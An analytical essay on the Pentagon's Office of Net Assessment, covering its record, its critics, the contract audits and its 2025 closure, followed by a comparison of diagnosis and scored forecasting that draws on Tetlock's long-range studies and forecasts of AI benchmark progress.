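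For the office's other judgments, the evidence is mostly what former staff say it got right. Testing such a claim requires knowing what the office wrote, when, how specifically, and who else was already saying the same thing. A warning that some country could become a serious rival will look right in most futures, and a correct judgment that many others in Washington shared doesn't show that a special office was needed. People also tend to remember a colleague's doubts more clearly once events have confirmed them.

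### Three claimed successes

Krepinevich defended the office in Foreign Affairs in April 2025, a few weeks after the Pentagon ordered its closure. In the article's opening, reproduced in CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), he argues that a dozen or so people with a research budget of roughly $20 million a year had "again and again" changed how American officials thought about strategy. Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist, also questioned the closure in a New York Times story excerpted in Joe.My.God.'s *Hegseth Shutters Pentagon Office On Future Wars*.

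According to Desch, the biography credits Marshall with three main contributions: recognising the revolution in precision warfare, predicting China's rise as a rival, and forcing a debate about the Soviet economy.

**Precision warfare.** This case has the best written evidence, because the 1992 study is public. Marshall's staff had noticed the idea in the 1970s, early by American standards, but they got it from Soviet officers. Desch heard from a retired officer that people in the Pentagon joked about the change of name from "military-technical revolution" to "revolution in military affairs", which they thought was meant to hide the idea's Soviet origins.

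The American engineers building the new weapons already knew that accuracy mattered. The office contributed the argument that armed forces would have to reorganise to get the full benefit, and it deserves credit for taking a rival's theory seriously. Whether the revolution arrived on time is harder to judge, because the study allowed 10 to 20 years "or longer". In 1999, after almost two decades of work on the subject, Marshall conceded that there were still no adequate models and no analytic framework for judging the effects of information warfare.

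Krepinevich writes that in the 1990s most of Washington expected China to become a responsible member of the international community, but the office's analysts concluded that it was intent on building the capabilities to overturn the American-led order. He thinks they were several decades ahead of the prevailing view.

The 1992 study did not single out China from the other possible competitors, so if the office did, it was probably later in the decade. By then, others were doing so too. Two American journalists, Richard Bernstein and Ross Munro, published *The Coming Conflict with China* in 1997, and Desch says that plenty of strategists reached the same conclusion without Marshall's help.

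The Pentagon's published strategy did not put competition with major powers ahead of terrorism until 2018. A firm conclusion in the mid-1990s would have been impressive, because it would have come about twenty years earlier, but outsiders can't tell whether it was firm without the documents. The claim about Chinese capabilities has held up better than the claim about intentions, since specialists still disagree about how much of the existing order Beijing wants to overturn.

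**Soviet economic weakness.** Marshall was probably right that the CIA's early estimates of the Soviet defence burden were too low. His claim was specific, and he held this view before the CIA revised its figures in 1976. It is the strongest of the three claims by the tests above, although others also doubted the CIA.

Defenders sometimes stretch it into something larger, that Marshall saw the Soviet Union's decline coming. Desch has several objections to that:

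- By the mid-1970s the CIA's own publications had made clear that the Soviet Union was not about to become the world's foremost economic power.
- Marshall consistently held that the Soviets were using their strategic resources more efficiently than the Americans, which turned out to be wrong.
- In a 1991 letter to a senior CIA official, Marshall wrote that the agency's estimates of Soviet defence programmes had been "the major foundation" of his office's work on military investment.

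The third objection is weaker than it looks, because Marshall could have relied on the CIA's data for want of anything better while thinking some of it was wrong. The second objection is stronger, and so is the evidence from Marshall's advice in 1972 to treat the arms competition as endless for planning purposes. The competition ended within twenty years. The assumption may have been prudent, but one would not expect it from someone who thought the rival was going broke.

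The dispute is still open partly because its participants have written much of its history. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* (2018) discusses two articles that revisited the American estimates of the Soviet economy, one of which Marshall wrote with another participant in the original debate.

### Desch's case against the office

Desch thought that admirers had exaggerated Marshall's influence and that Marshall had exaggerated threats. To assess Marshall's influence, Desch searched the memoirs of the defense secretaries Marshall had served. He found only two references to him, a perfunctory one by Harold Brown and a warm one by Donald Rumsfeld, who praised Marshall's thinking on the Soviet threat and military technology.

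This shows that most of those who wrote memoirs did not think Marshall worth mentioning to the public. They may still have listened to him, since an official may have good reasons to leave a secret adviser out of a book. But two mentions are little evidence for his admirers' claim that he was near the centre of American strategy for four decades.

On the second charge, Desch quotes Marshall's description of a "well-financed, steadily growing, increasingly effective" Soviet effort to catch up in military technology. He also cites the "missile gap", the mistaken belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. Desch argues that Marshall had access to secret intelligence that should have shown him the gap was a myth, yet he worked for the Kennedy campaign, which made an issue of it. Marshall also contributed to Team B, a 1970s exercise in which outside hard-liners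 reviewed the CIA's evidence and reached much gloomier conclusions than the CIA had.

An old Pentagon joke called Marshall's staff the "Office of Threat Inflation". The Washington Examiner's *Hear No Evil* rejects the label, quoting an American specialist on the Russian military who pointed out that Robert Gates, Secretary of Defense from 2006 to 2011, had no problem with Marshall. That is good evidence against the claim that Marshall outmanoeuvred his superiors, but a superior could have been satisfied with him and still have received inflated threat assessments for years.

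A better reply is Krepinevich and Watts's claim in their biography that Marshall diagnosed weaknesses in the Warsaw Pact's conventional forces early and challenged the "exaggerated threat" to NATO that the intelligence agencies presented. His office also sponsored interviews with Soviet émigrés, which revealed ethnic divisions and demographic problems in the Red Army. If this account is right, the office was less alarmed than the rest of the government about one of the most important questions of the Cold War. Desch does not dispute the interviews, but asks why Marshall, knowing all this, still felt such urgency about the arms race.

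He also argues that the easy American victory over Iraq in 1991 is more consistent with the views of the academics who had thought NATO could hold in Central Europe than with Eliot Cohen's criticism of them. That inference is weak, because Iraq fought alone, in open desert, against a coalition that had almost six months to prepare, while NATO might have had only days.

Desch also charges that Marshall's preoccupation with China and the military revolution led him to ignore terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001. A defender could answer that the office existed to study long competitions between states, and that al-Qaeda was the responsibility of the CIA and FBI. But the office's admirers count its choice of subjects among its main skills, and an office that gets credit for choosing China should also lose some credit for the subjects it passed over.

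Much of Desch's evidence is about what Marshall said and whom he worked with, some of it from Marshall's years at RAND, rather than the office's assessments. Those assessments were secret, which left Desch little choice and limits his critics and Marshall's critics in the same way.

### Why a list of successes gives no success rate

Suppose an office makes 100 important judgments, of which 40 turn out right and 60 wrong (these figures are invented). Former staff like to talk about the successes, so one in five successes becomes public, but only one in thirty failures does. Outsiders then know of 8 successes and 2 failures, and may conclude that the office is right 80 percent of the time.

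Another office makes 40 judgments and gets 32 right and 8 wrong. A quarter of each become public, so outsiders again know of 8 successes and 2 failures, but this office really is right 80 percent of the time.

The general formula is short. If p is the true success rate, s the chance that a success becomes public and f the chance that a failure does, then the success rate that outsiders see is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

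For the first office, the visible rate is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02), or 80 percent, although the true rate, p, is only 40 percent. To work back from the visible rate to the true one, an outsider must know how s compares with f, and nobody outside the Office of Net Assessment knows that for its judgments. Critics who publicise failures can also push the visible rate below the true one. A longer list of examples from supporters or critics would not fix this.

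Even the total number of judgments is unclear. Desch counted about 25 net assessments in four decades. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2022) counted 71 products by the office's staff and 303 by contractors between March 2016 and November 2020 alone. A "product" could be a two-page memorandum that took less than a week or an assessment that took many years.

The defenders' list is also selective because nearly all of it comes from Marshall's years. James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, succeeded him in May 2015 and ran the office for almost ten years, but hardly any of its judgments from that period are public.

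Krepinevich and Watts, who defend the office, had both worked for Marshall. Desch cites a report that their think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, received almost $3 million a year from Marshall's office, about 40 percent of the think tank's budget. Mahnken later became the centre's president. The office employed or paid most of the people who know its work best, so their testimony is not independent.

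### Secrecy, and what the inspector general checked

The office restricted access to its work even within the government. Cohen wrote in 2019 that some of its products "went to only one or two consumers" (quoted in The New York Times, 2025). The inspector general reported that the office delivered nearly everything on paper, with strict limits on sharing it, and that the director decided who received what. The inspector general also reported that senior officials had no way to search for whether the office had already studied a subject.

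That secrecy makes the office's judgments hard to score, but not necessarily impossible. People with security clearances could take every net assessment from before 2000, list the main judgments before looking up the outcomes, and have specialists with no ties to the office score them. They could also compare each judgment with what the CIA and the State Department were saying in the same year. There are only about 25 assessments in all, so they would not need to take a sample.

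The inspector general's staff read 14 of the office's secret internal products and 15 of its contractors'. They checked whether the products fulfilled the duties in the Pentagon's directive, not whether their conclusions had proved correct, and found that the office was carrying out its mission. They also interviewed five senior officials who routinely received the products. All five found them useful, and one said that an existing study of Chinese strategic plans had saved his organisation from paying for its own. However, the evaluators had not chosen the five at random, and officials can find a study useful years before anyone knows whether its conclusions are correct.

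The evaluators were less happy with the office's methods. It had no written procedures for choosing, producing, reviewing or validating its internal work, and they found no sign that anyone checked whether analysts had documentation for their sources. The office's chief of staff told them that a net assessment is "more art" than science. Baker refused to adopt written procedures, arguing that elaborate regulations do not produce good intellectual work and that the burden would outweigh the benefits.

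He may well have been right about creativity, but recording sources doesn't restrict what an analyst can conclude. Without a record, a later reviewer can't tell whether a correct judgment came from good evidence or luck.

### Grassley and the contracts

Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, has scrutinized the office since 2019, mainly over its contracts. He began with Stefan Halper, a professor whom Fox News identifies as an FBI informant on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Halper received more than $1 million for several research projects. Grassley told the Senate that the office had not required Halper to show he had spoken to the people he cited, who included Russian intelligence officers (Congressional Record, 2020).

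The inspector general found in 2019 that the records were incomplete, which leaves open whether Halper did the work. The Washington Times (2020) reports that Baker told Grassley that what Halper delivered was "high quality" and met the terms of the contracts.

The problems were not limited to Halper. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment’s Contract Administration Procedures* (January 2022) examined 23 of 92 contracts awarded since late 2015. The auditors concluded that officials had improperly approved invoices worth $9.8 million and that the office might not have received everything it paid for. They put much of the blame on Washington Headquarters Services, the Pentagon agency that handled the contracts.

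The evaluation that March provides better evidence about quality. Two of the office's analysts normally graded each proposal, and the office's rules barred it from funding any that both graded "marginal". It funded one such proposal anyway, for about $361,000. It also paid about $649,000 for a study called "Civilization and Barbarism in Future World Politics". A reviewer of that proposal had written, "I read this five times and I'm still not sure" what it was for, and said he would hide the report from most of the department. When the evaluators asked about these awards, Baker and his chief of staff did not know why the office had made them.

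According to Fox News, Adam Lovinger, an analyst in the office, complained to Baker in 2016 that he had heard people call the contractors' studies "derivative" and "college-level". He said one study was copied from a World Bank report.

Grassley's attacks on particular subjects are less persuasive. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Grassley (2025) criticized a 2009 workshop report on Americans as a warlike people, which traced their belligerence partly to Scotch-Irish culture, and a paper on Vladimir Putin's neurological development. He wrote that neither had anything to do with the office's mission. But a net assessment is supposed to cover the habits of both sides and the people who lead them. The papers may have been relevant but poor, as speculation about national character or a foreign leader's brain often is.

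His most serious charge is that by June 2020 the office had not completed a net assessment, the kind of study it was named after, since 2007. According to The Washington Times, the charge came from Baker's own testimony at an administrative hearing. Yet the inspector general, relying on the office's annual report, wrote that the office issued two "net assessment products" in the 2020 fiscal year, which ended that September. Both statements could be true. The two products may have been preliminary net assessments, which the office distinguished from mature ones, or they may have come out after Baker testified. If the charge is right, the office completed no net assessments for almost thirteen years, including Marshall's last seven there.

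Grassley could not settle the matter because the office would not let him publish what it had funded. In January 2020 he asked for a list of its contracts, and the office sent one that was entirely classified. In July Baker refused to declassify it. Grassley complained in the Congressional Record (2022) that the office either had never had a full account of Halper's contracts or was obstructing Congress. The inspector general partly supported his broader complaint about secrecy. When the evaluators asked for the titles of the contractors' studies, the office marked the list secret, although each title was unclassified. The evaluators also found that the office misused a marking that bars foreign readers.

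### Influence and accuracy

Whether an office is right and whether it influences policy are separate questions. Desch thinks that Marshall's enthusiasm for the military revolution encouraged Rumsfeld's faith in high-tech warfare, which contributed to the failed occupation of Iraq after 2003. Krepinevich and Watts say that Marshall had doubts about the plans for that war, but any doubts he had did not stop it.

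Desch's two main charges pull against each other here. If Marshall had little influence, his exaggerations can't have done much harm.

Acting on a diagnosis can also make it look wrong. If an assessor warns that the United States is losing its lead in submarines, and the Navy responds by building better ones, the lead may recover. Someone checking the warning ten years later would need to know about the Navy's response before calling it a mistake.

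The office is cheap enough that its defenders don't need to claim a high success rate. Its $20 million budget is about 0.002 percent of an $850 billion defence budget, so one good judgment about what kind of war to prepare for could make up for decades of bad ones. But this argument works only if officials can tell the good judgments from the bad, because a mistaken assessment that persuades a Secretary of Defense can cost far more than the office does.

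### Closure and partial return

On 13 March 2025, five weeks after Grassley's letter, Hegseth ordered the office's "disestablishment". According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, his memorandum reassigned its civilian staff, sent its military officers back to their services, and told contracting officials to terminate its contracts. It also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan to rebuild the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. In *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025), the Pentagon's spokesman spoke of accountability, efficiency and "the most pressing national security challenges", but did not claim that the office's judgments had been wrong.

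*Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), an RSIS commentary from Singapore, argued that closing the office would push the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and strengthen China's position in a future confrontation. This forecast assumes that the office's advice had been good.

On 24 October 2025 the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form with a smaller budget. Yet *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), the Pentagon historical office's official list, current to June 2026, has the director of net assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". The entry gives 13 March 2025 as the end of both the office and the director's post, and mentions no restoration.

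The two accounts are probably compatible. The historians say that their list is not comprehensive, and it mainly records senior posts. In the same chapter they include the Pentagon's privacy and civil liberties post, which Hegseth demoted in October 2025, and they do not say it was abolished. Most likely, then, a smaller Office of Net Assessment exists, but its head no longer has Marshall and Baker's rank of principal adviser to the Secretary. The public record does not show whether the new office still sends its assessments straight to the Secretary. That matters more than the title, because reporting directly to the Secretary kept other officials from weakening the office's conclusions.

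### The British and Australian versions

Other governments have adapted the idea. In 2021 Britain announced a Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge. Its staff were to compare Britain with its rivals and to question the defence ministry's own assumptions, using methods such as war games and red teams. The main change was to make that questioning an explicit part of the job, though Marshall's office had often done it in practice.

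Australia has moved further from Marshall's model than Britain has. The government's 2023 defence review recommended using net assessment as the basis for planning the armed forces, a use that Marshall had ruled out and Rhodes opposed. An assessment is harder to ignore when the force plan depends on it. But overstating a threat at sea may then help the navy get more ships, which could give the navy a reason to slant the data it provides to the assessor.

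## Whether a diagnosis is easier to defend than a forecast

Outsiders cannot score the Pentagon office's judgments, so its record does not show whether a diagnosis is a better form of expert judgment than a forecast. The evidence about forecasts is much better. Since the 1980s psychologists have recorded experts' predictions and waited to see what happened, in some cases for 25 years. More recently they have done the same with predictions about AI.

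People who call a diagnosis more "defensible" than a forecast can mean that it is more likely to be true, that others can check it more easily, or that its author is less likely to be blamed. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

### The case for diagnosis

A diagnosis can be checked sooner than a forecast if the facts are public and easy to count. If an analyst writes that a country has 300 warships, a reader can check the number today, but a reader of a forecast for 2036 has to wait. Net assessors often study facts that are neither public nor easy to count. Economists, for example, still disagree about the Soviet defence burden 35 years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that examined old long-range forecasts, notes that even a precise forecast may be hard to check if the information is private or untrustworthy. The same is true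 of a diagnosis. Claims about causes are even harder to check, as the example of the missiles facing Taiwan showed.

A rival, unlike the weather, can defeat a forecast by reacting to it, but this is not much of a reason to prefer diagnosis. If the Pentagon predicts that Chinese submarines will use a certain strait, and Chinese planners find out, they can choose another. The Pentagon office keeps its work secret, though, so a rival more often reacts to what a government does because of a forecast, and governments act on diagnoses too. If the US Air Force exploits a weakness that an assessor found in Soviet radar, the Soviets may fix the radar, and then the diagnosis is out of date. The chance of such reactions is a reason to revise any judgment about a rival often.

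The argument about unprecedented events is better. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases. There was no base rate for the collapse of a nuclear superpower, so in 1980 a 7 percent estimate for the Soviet Union would have looked more exact than the evidence allowed. But an analyst with no comparable cases will also struggle to establish causes. The Soviet Union had a weak economy, restless nationalities and an ageing leadership, and no earlier collapse could show which of these mattered most.

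Even when precedents exist, a forecaster has to decide which ones count. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring experts' political forecasts, had to make this choice when he asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. In 1988 he listed 21 plausible candidates, and by 2013 three of them had tested weapons and declared themselves nuclear powers, a rate of 14 percent (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*). If he had listed every country, the rate would have been about 2 percent. Forecasters therefore need some understanding of the subject, in effect a rough diagnosis, before they have a base rate to use.

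Finally, Bracken argues for looking for neglected questions, because he thinks large organisations often have no estimate, not even a wrong one, for the problems that matter most. An air force that raises its estimate of the chance of a familiar threat from 30 to 35 percent will probably buy the same aircraft as before, but one that discovers a threat it had never considered may change its plans completely.

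Forecasting tournaments don't find such questions, because the organisers write the questions before forecasting starts. Tetlock and his co-authors largely accept this point, and say that expertise has less to do with calculation than with "framing incisive questions". But an analyst who has found a neglected question can still put a number on the answer. Choosing a question also involves a forecast. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) observe in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentators on their study, that people who try to write questions of the right difficulty have to become forecasters themselves. Similarly, an assessor who studies China's submarines rather than its cavalry expects the submarines to matter more.

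### Judgments that nobody can score

In 1951 American intelligence agencies warned that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility", though no attack came. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had worked on the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. A State Department official had thought the phrase meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

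Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner retell this story in *Superforecasting* (2015). They complain that nobody can show vague language to be wrong, so the people who use it never find out how good their judgment is. A more precise statement can be useful even when it is wrong. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) lists old forecasts, including one from 1980 that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The real figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecasters could see that their estimate was a few percent too high and look for the reason.

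Net assessors are especially open to this complaint. In *The Department of Defense Needs to Relearn the (Almost) Lost Art*, Clark, Patt and Walton argue that the Pentagon should do more net assessment, but they concede that the method has no fixed structure and that its results are "idiosyncratic". They regard the creativity this allows as a strength, and it may well be one, but it also means that two assessors studying China may answer different questions, and then nobody can say which was closer to the truth.

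Numerical forecasts can still be ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is chief scientist, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios of AI progress in December 2030. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected that FRI had reported the answers as the chances of the scenarios, when at most they were the chances that each scenario would match reality best. FRI agreed to correct this. The reader also suspected that the answers were not probabilities, since expecting 30 percent of a panel to choose a scenario is different from giving it a 30 percent chance. Misreporting the answers was a serious mistake for a forecasting organisation, but the reader could find it because FRI had published the exact question and the figures.

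### Why a decision needs a likelihood

Suppose a Secretary of Defense can spend $2 billion on aircraft shelters that would prevent $20 billion of losses if an attack came. If C is the cost of the shelters, L the loss they would prevent and p the chance of an attack, they are worth buying when:

p > C / L

Here the threshold is 10 percent. A Secretary who reads that the threat "is growing" and decides against the shelters has acted as if the chance were below 10 percent, perhaps without thinking of a number. If the report leaves out the probability, somebody who has studied the question less will supply it.

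In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and economist Richard Zeckhauser argue that a decision-maker can always reduce a range of probability estimates to a single figure without losing anything the decision requires. They discuss the spring of 2011, when American officials were debating whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The officials' estimates ranged from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that intelligence analysts express their confidence separately, by saying how far the figure might move if new information arrived.

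The example suggests that diagnosis can require probabilities too. Whether bin Laden was in the compound was a question about the present, but Obama's decision on whether to send a team depended on how likely the team was to find him.

Friedman, Zeckhauser, Tetlock and two colleagues tested whether analysts can make distinctions as fine as 60 percent versus 70 percent. They rounded nearly 900,000 geopolitical forecasts to the few levels that ordinary verbal phrases can express, and accuracy fell. Most of those forecasts looked ahead by months, however, so they are weak evidence that anyone can make such fine distinctions about events 20 years away.

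### The forecast inside "getting worse"

Statements about a trend raise a related problem, because readers will usually extend the trend. METR, which tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of software task that a system can complete, defined as the time the task takes a skilled person. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had both estimated that this length doubled every 5.5 months, revised their estimates to 4 and 4.5 months respectively.

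They were describing the present, and they changed their estimate partly because they had re-examined data they already had. But if the trend continues for two years, task length will grow about 21-fold with a doubling time of 5.5 months and 64-fold with a doubling time of 4 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland openly use the figure as an input to forecasts of when AI will automate coding. An analyst who reported only that "task length is doubling every four months" would lead most readers to make much the same forecast, but could later deny having made one.

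### How accuracy falls with distance

The arguments against diagnosis would matter less if long-range forecasting were hopeless, because adding numbers would then gain little. Tetlock's earlier work gave some grounds for thinking it was hopeless. In the forecasts he collected in the 1980s and 1990s, specialists looking one to five years ahead had trouble beating well-informed people from other fields and, on subjects such as changes of leader, simple extrapolation. Their accuracy also fell as the events became more distant.

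He had also asked a few questions about the next 10 and 25 years, the last of which came due in 2022. In 1988 he asked 13 forecasters, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons, how likely each of his 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test. In 1997 he asked 34 people, 11 of them specialists in proliferation and nine in border disputes, about a similar list. The 1997 questions also covered 40 possible changes to national borders, such as a secession in Sudan or a war between Russia and Ukraine.

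Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers with a Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome:

(f − x)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happened and 0.81 if it did not, while always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

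| Question | Years ahead | How often change happened | Always predicting no change | Always predicting the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
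| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasts of rare events can score well without much skill, so it is more useful to compare the scores with those of the two simple rules. The base-rate rule is hard to beat because it uses the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time. Both groups beat it on both subjects, even at 25 years.

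Specialists did much better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to countries that did go nuclear and 9 percent to those that did not, while non-specialists gave 52 and 13 percent. On borders, specialist knowledge made no significant difference, and errors grew with the forecast horizon about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. If accuracy kept declining at the rate a fitted curve suggests, then soon after the 50-year mark border forecasts would be no better than answering 50 percent to every question.

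The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the three commentators, suggests that proliferation has more regular causes than border changes do, because a country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, while borders change for many local reasons. Etel Solingen, another commentator, suspects that non-specialists relied too heavily on the simple theory that any insecure country able to build a bomb eventually will. The forecasts fit her suggestion fairly well, since non-specialists gave Japan and South Korea a 10 percent chance each and specialists gave them 5 percent.

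This supports diagnosis only when it comes with forecasts. In 1997, one specialist explained that many states could build nuclear weapons but that powerful forces deterred them. The specialist worried most about South Asia and North Korea, where nationalism would be stronger than sanctions, and thought North Korea was 5 to 10 years away from a weapon. North Korea tested its first one nine years later. The researchers picked this example after the event, but it shows what a short diagnosis with a date attached can look like. The results on borders are a warning that people can know a lot about a subject without being able to forecast it.

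The study has serious weaknesses, which the paper lists at length. It covered slow-moving subjects, chosen to give forecasters a fair chance. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percent, so 65 percent of answers were zero. Only three countries went nuclear. According to the reply to commentators, a government that acted whenever the specialists' five-year forecast reached 30 percent would have caught 82 percent of proliferation events, with false alarms in only 4 percent of the other cases. But Pakistan was the only country on the lists to go nuclear within five years of a forecast, so the 82 percent seems to mean that nine of the 11 specialists asked in 1997 were right about Pakistan.

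Tetlock and colleagues also asked forecasters in 1997 for the chance of nuclear war within 25 years. The proliferation specialists gave an average of 11 percent, and the others gave 18 percent. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse than everyone else, and nobody knows how close that came to happening. For disasters of this kind, Tetlock and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) if the event happens, where f is the forecast probability. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe 1 percent, another gives it 10 percent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are close, at 0.98 and 0.81. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, so the penalty for almost ruling it out is twice as large.

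Another finding is that people tend to think of risks as fixed tendencies with no time limit, such as "this regime is aggressive", and adjust their estimates too little when asked about a longer period. If the risk is 10 percent in every five years, it is 41 percent over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Most participants whose first estimate was 10 percent or more gave estimates for longer periods that were lower than this calculation implies. The proliferation specialists came closest to it. An official who reads a diagnosis with no probabilities has to make the same conversion, and will probably do it worse.

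### Forecasts of AI benchmarks

AI is a harder test because it changes quickly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 people for forecasts on 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some were experts on the subjects and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 questions are now known. Four were about AI performance on tests: mathematics problems (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), comprehension of long texts (QuALITY), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, and the resulting Brier score if each outcome is treated as a yes-or-no event.

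| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

These scores are much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. They are a little unfair, because everything in the table happened, so someone who believed every prediction about AI would have scored a perfect zero. The forecasters were not cautious about all technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50.

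Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, they failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat trend extension either.

The same thing happened in a later survey. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four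 best earlier systems had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The forecast was still badly wrong, but the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest.

Other forecasters have done better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says participants in its 2025 survey were collectively about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue growth. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and people who take such a survey probably follow AI closely. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters may also have learned from their mistakes. In the institute's 2026 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median date for AI to succeed at 80 percent of eight-hour software tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

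This record weakens the claim that a panel's number is automatically better than an analyst's description. An analyst in 2022 who had carefully measured the trend in test scores and assumed it would continue would probably have done as well as most of the panel, but that assumption is itself a forecast. The description "language models are improving quickly but still make elementary mistakes in mathematics" was true in 2022, and nobody would fault its author today, but it would not have helped anyone decide whether to expect an Olympiad gold in 2025 or 2035.

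Probabilities for distant risks have even less evidence to support them. FRI found no relationship between how accurate people had been on the resolved questions and how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. A sceptical post, *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, argues that such figures read more like opinion polls than predictions. That seems fair for 2100, since nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead. The figures still show how far apart the two sides are, which would be unclear if they used words such as "serious" instead.

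### Attaching forecasts to a diagnosis

A forecast given only as a probability can also hide disagreement about the reasoning behind it. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18 percent chance of having nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20 percent chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90 percent chance of getting the bomb. The other thinks it has a 90 percent chance of surviving but, if it does, only a 20 percent chance of getting the bomb. Their forecasts are identical, but they disagree about how stable the regime is and how likely it is to get the bomb if it survives, both of which a government would want to know.

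Officials also need to know what would change the odds. Replying to the political scientist Paul Poast, the third commentator, the researchers agree that knowing Iran has a 30 percent chance of going nuclear is much less useful than knowing how that chance would change if the United States eased sanctions or threatened an attack. They describe a wide gap between what forecasting researchers can offer and what specialists in world politics need.

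A sensible way to narrow the gap is to attach forecasts to the diagnosis. The analyst names a few indicators with dates, says who will measure them, and gives each a probability under stated conditions. Rival explanations should imply different results for at least one indicator. METR (2025) and FRI have tried a version of this for AI by asking eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, and how it would affect society, if certain hypothetical results occurred.

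For example, the Taiwan diagnosis, written as if in 2006, attributed Beijing's missile programme to the low cost of missiles. A colleague might have attributed it to Beijing's wish to deter a declaration of independence, in which case better relations would slow the programme. The table lists three forecasts for the end of 2011 under each explanation. All the probabilities and outcomes are invented.

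| Indicator | Cost explanation | Political explanation | Outcome | Brier score, cost | Brier score, political |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If missiles stay cheaper than interceptors, China has at least 1,000 facing Taiwan | 90% | 80% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| If missiles stay cheaper than interceptors, Taiwan can stop a smaller share of them than in 2006 | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| If formal talks resume by 2009, China adds at least 50 missiles in the next two years | 70% | 20% | No | 0.49 | 0.04 |
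| Average | | | | 0.18 | 0.08 |

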